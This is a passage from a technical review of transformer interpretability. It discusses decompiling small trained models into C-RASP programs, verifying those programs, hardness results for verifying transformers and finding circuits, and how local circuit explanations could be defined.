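A program for nested brackets shows how a model computes a count from attention heads that return only proportions. Brackets may be nested up to four deep, so the model has to track the current depth. It compares the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of the start marker, which appears exactly once. After the start marker and `((()`, the shares are 1/5 for the marker, 3/5 for opening brackets and 1/5 for closing ones. The depth is (3/5 − 1/5) / (1/5) = 2, so the model allows another opening bracket but not the end of the string.

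Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model's prediction at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. They used models with up to four layers, trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on up to 150.

| Tasks | Model generalised to longer inputs: decompiled | Model didn't generalise: decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
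| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

They regard this as the most direct evidence yet that transformers which generalise to longer inputs run short programs, and it is good evidence. It is less certain that a model which can't be decompiled has no readable algorithm, because the method failed on five languages on which the models did generalise. For at least one of these, nesting up to three deep, the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work. The models that track cups also seem to follow a recognisable algorithm, although they fail on inputs slightly longer than those they were trained on.

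The method has only been tried on small models that each do one task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think that a whole language model is too varied to be a short program, but that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads suggest this is possible, because they do much the same thing as a copying program the method recovered.

### Checking a program once it is found

A recovered program is useful partly because a computer can prove things about it. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, check C-RASP programs by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good verification tools. Each count becomes a running total that increases by 0 or 1 at each position. The tools can then try to prove, for example, that two programs accept the same strings at every length,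 which no finite number of tests could establish.

No algorithm can answer such questions for every C-RASP program. Yet Jiang and colleagues report that learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark they drew from the literature.

These two lines of work could be combined by decompiling a model and then verifying the resulting program, because Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a restricted version of their language is equivalent to C-RASP. But a proof about the program would not automatically apply to the model, since the two may disagree on up to 10% of inputs. For a safety property, those could be exactly the inputs that matter. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about automata extracted from recurrent networks, where proofs carry over to the network only under additional conditions.

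### The worst case and the cases that matter

Verifying the transformer itself would avoid this gap, but the worst-case results are discouraging. The first two rows of the table are from Bergsträßer and colleagues. The others are from *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), which credits the third row to Sälzer and colleagues.

| Model | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
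| Hard attention, inputs of any length | Does it accept any string? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hard attention, inputs of any length | Do two models accept the same strings? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two layers of softmax attention, no masking or positional encodings, inputs of any length | Does it accept any string? | Undecidable |
| Two causal layers with one head each, inputs of bounded length | Does it never give a certain output? | co-NP-complete |

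An EXPSPACE-complete problem can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For the problem in the last row, anyone can confirm a bad input by running the model on it, but no known method can always prove that no bad input exists without something like an exponential search.

Finding the smallest interpretability circuit is also hard. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that explaining a system through its circuits is computationally hard even under ideal conditions, and that approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. Part of the reason is that there are so many candidate circuits. GPT-2 has 32,500 edges, which have 2^32,500 subsets.

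The strongest kind of minimality, cardinal minimality, requires that no faithful circuit has fewer components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines weaker kinds. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, which takes one test per component to check. It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing either one could change the answer, but removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a circuit that contains both can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal.

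Hardness results of this kind imply that every method must run into difficulty on some models, but trained models may not be among them. The EXPSPACE proof relies on transformers that encode extremely large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters and may be easier to verify. The difficulty of finding circuits in trained models depends largely on whether networks implement their capabilities through small circuits, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call the circuit hypothesis in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

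The successes with C-RASP benchmarks and decompiled models only partly support this optimism, because both involve short programs for simple tasks. Avoiding large counters would not be enough either, because the co-NP result already holds for transformers with two layers, no feedforward blocks and a fixed vocabulary.

### One prompt or a class of prompts

A decompiled program is a global explanation, meaning it covers every input to the task, while most interpretability circuits are local explanations. Barcelo and colleagues note that researchers typically find a circuit for a particular prompt and test its faithfulness on prompts of very similar form. Seminar participants discussed how to define a valid local explanation but didn't settle on a definition.

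A definition that considers only the model's output on one prompt is too weak. "Always say Austin" reproduces the model's answer when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues rule this out by replacing the Texas features with California features, but they took the California features from another prompt, about Oakland. Even an explanation of one prompt therefore relies on other prompts to determine which changes count as reasonable.

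When a circuit is meant to explain a model's behavior on a class of prompts, it is hard to define which prompts belong to the class. If researchers can decide this after testing, almost any circuit counts as valid, because they can limit the class to the prompts on which it happens to work. Circuits can also be tied to input length. When a model copies a string, the token it needs could be at any position, so a circuit for the whole task has to connect the output to every position, and it applies only to strings of that length. A program replaces all these connections with one instruction to find the matching token.

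A workable definition would probably have to specify the set of prompts, the permitted interventions and the tolerated error before any test. Researchers could use decompiled models to compare candidate definitions. For example, they could find a circuit for the bracket model on strings that start with four opening brackets, then use each definition to predict which other strings the circuit should still hold for. Once checked against the model on those strings, the recovered program would show whether the model computes its answer the same way there. If a definition often predicted wrongly here, researchers would have little reason to trust it for a language model, for which nobody has the program.
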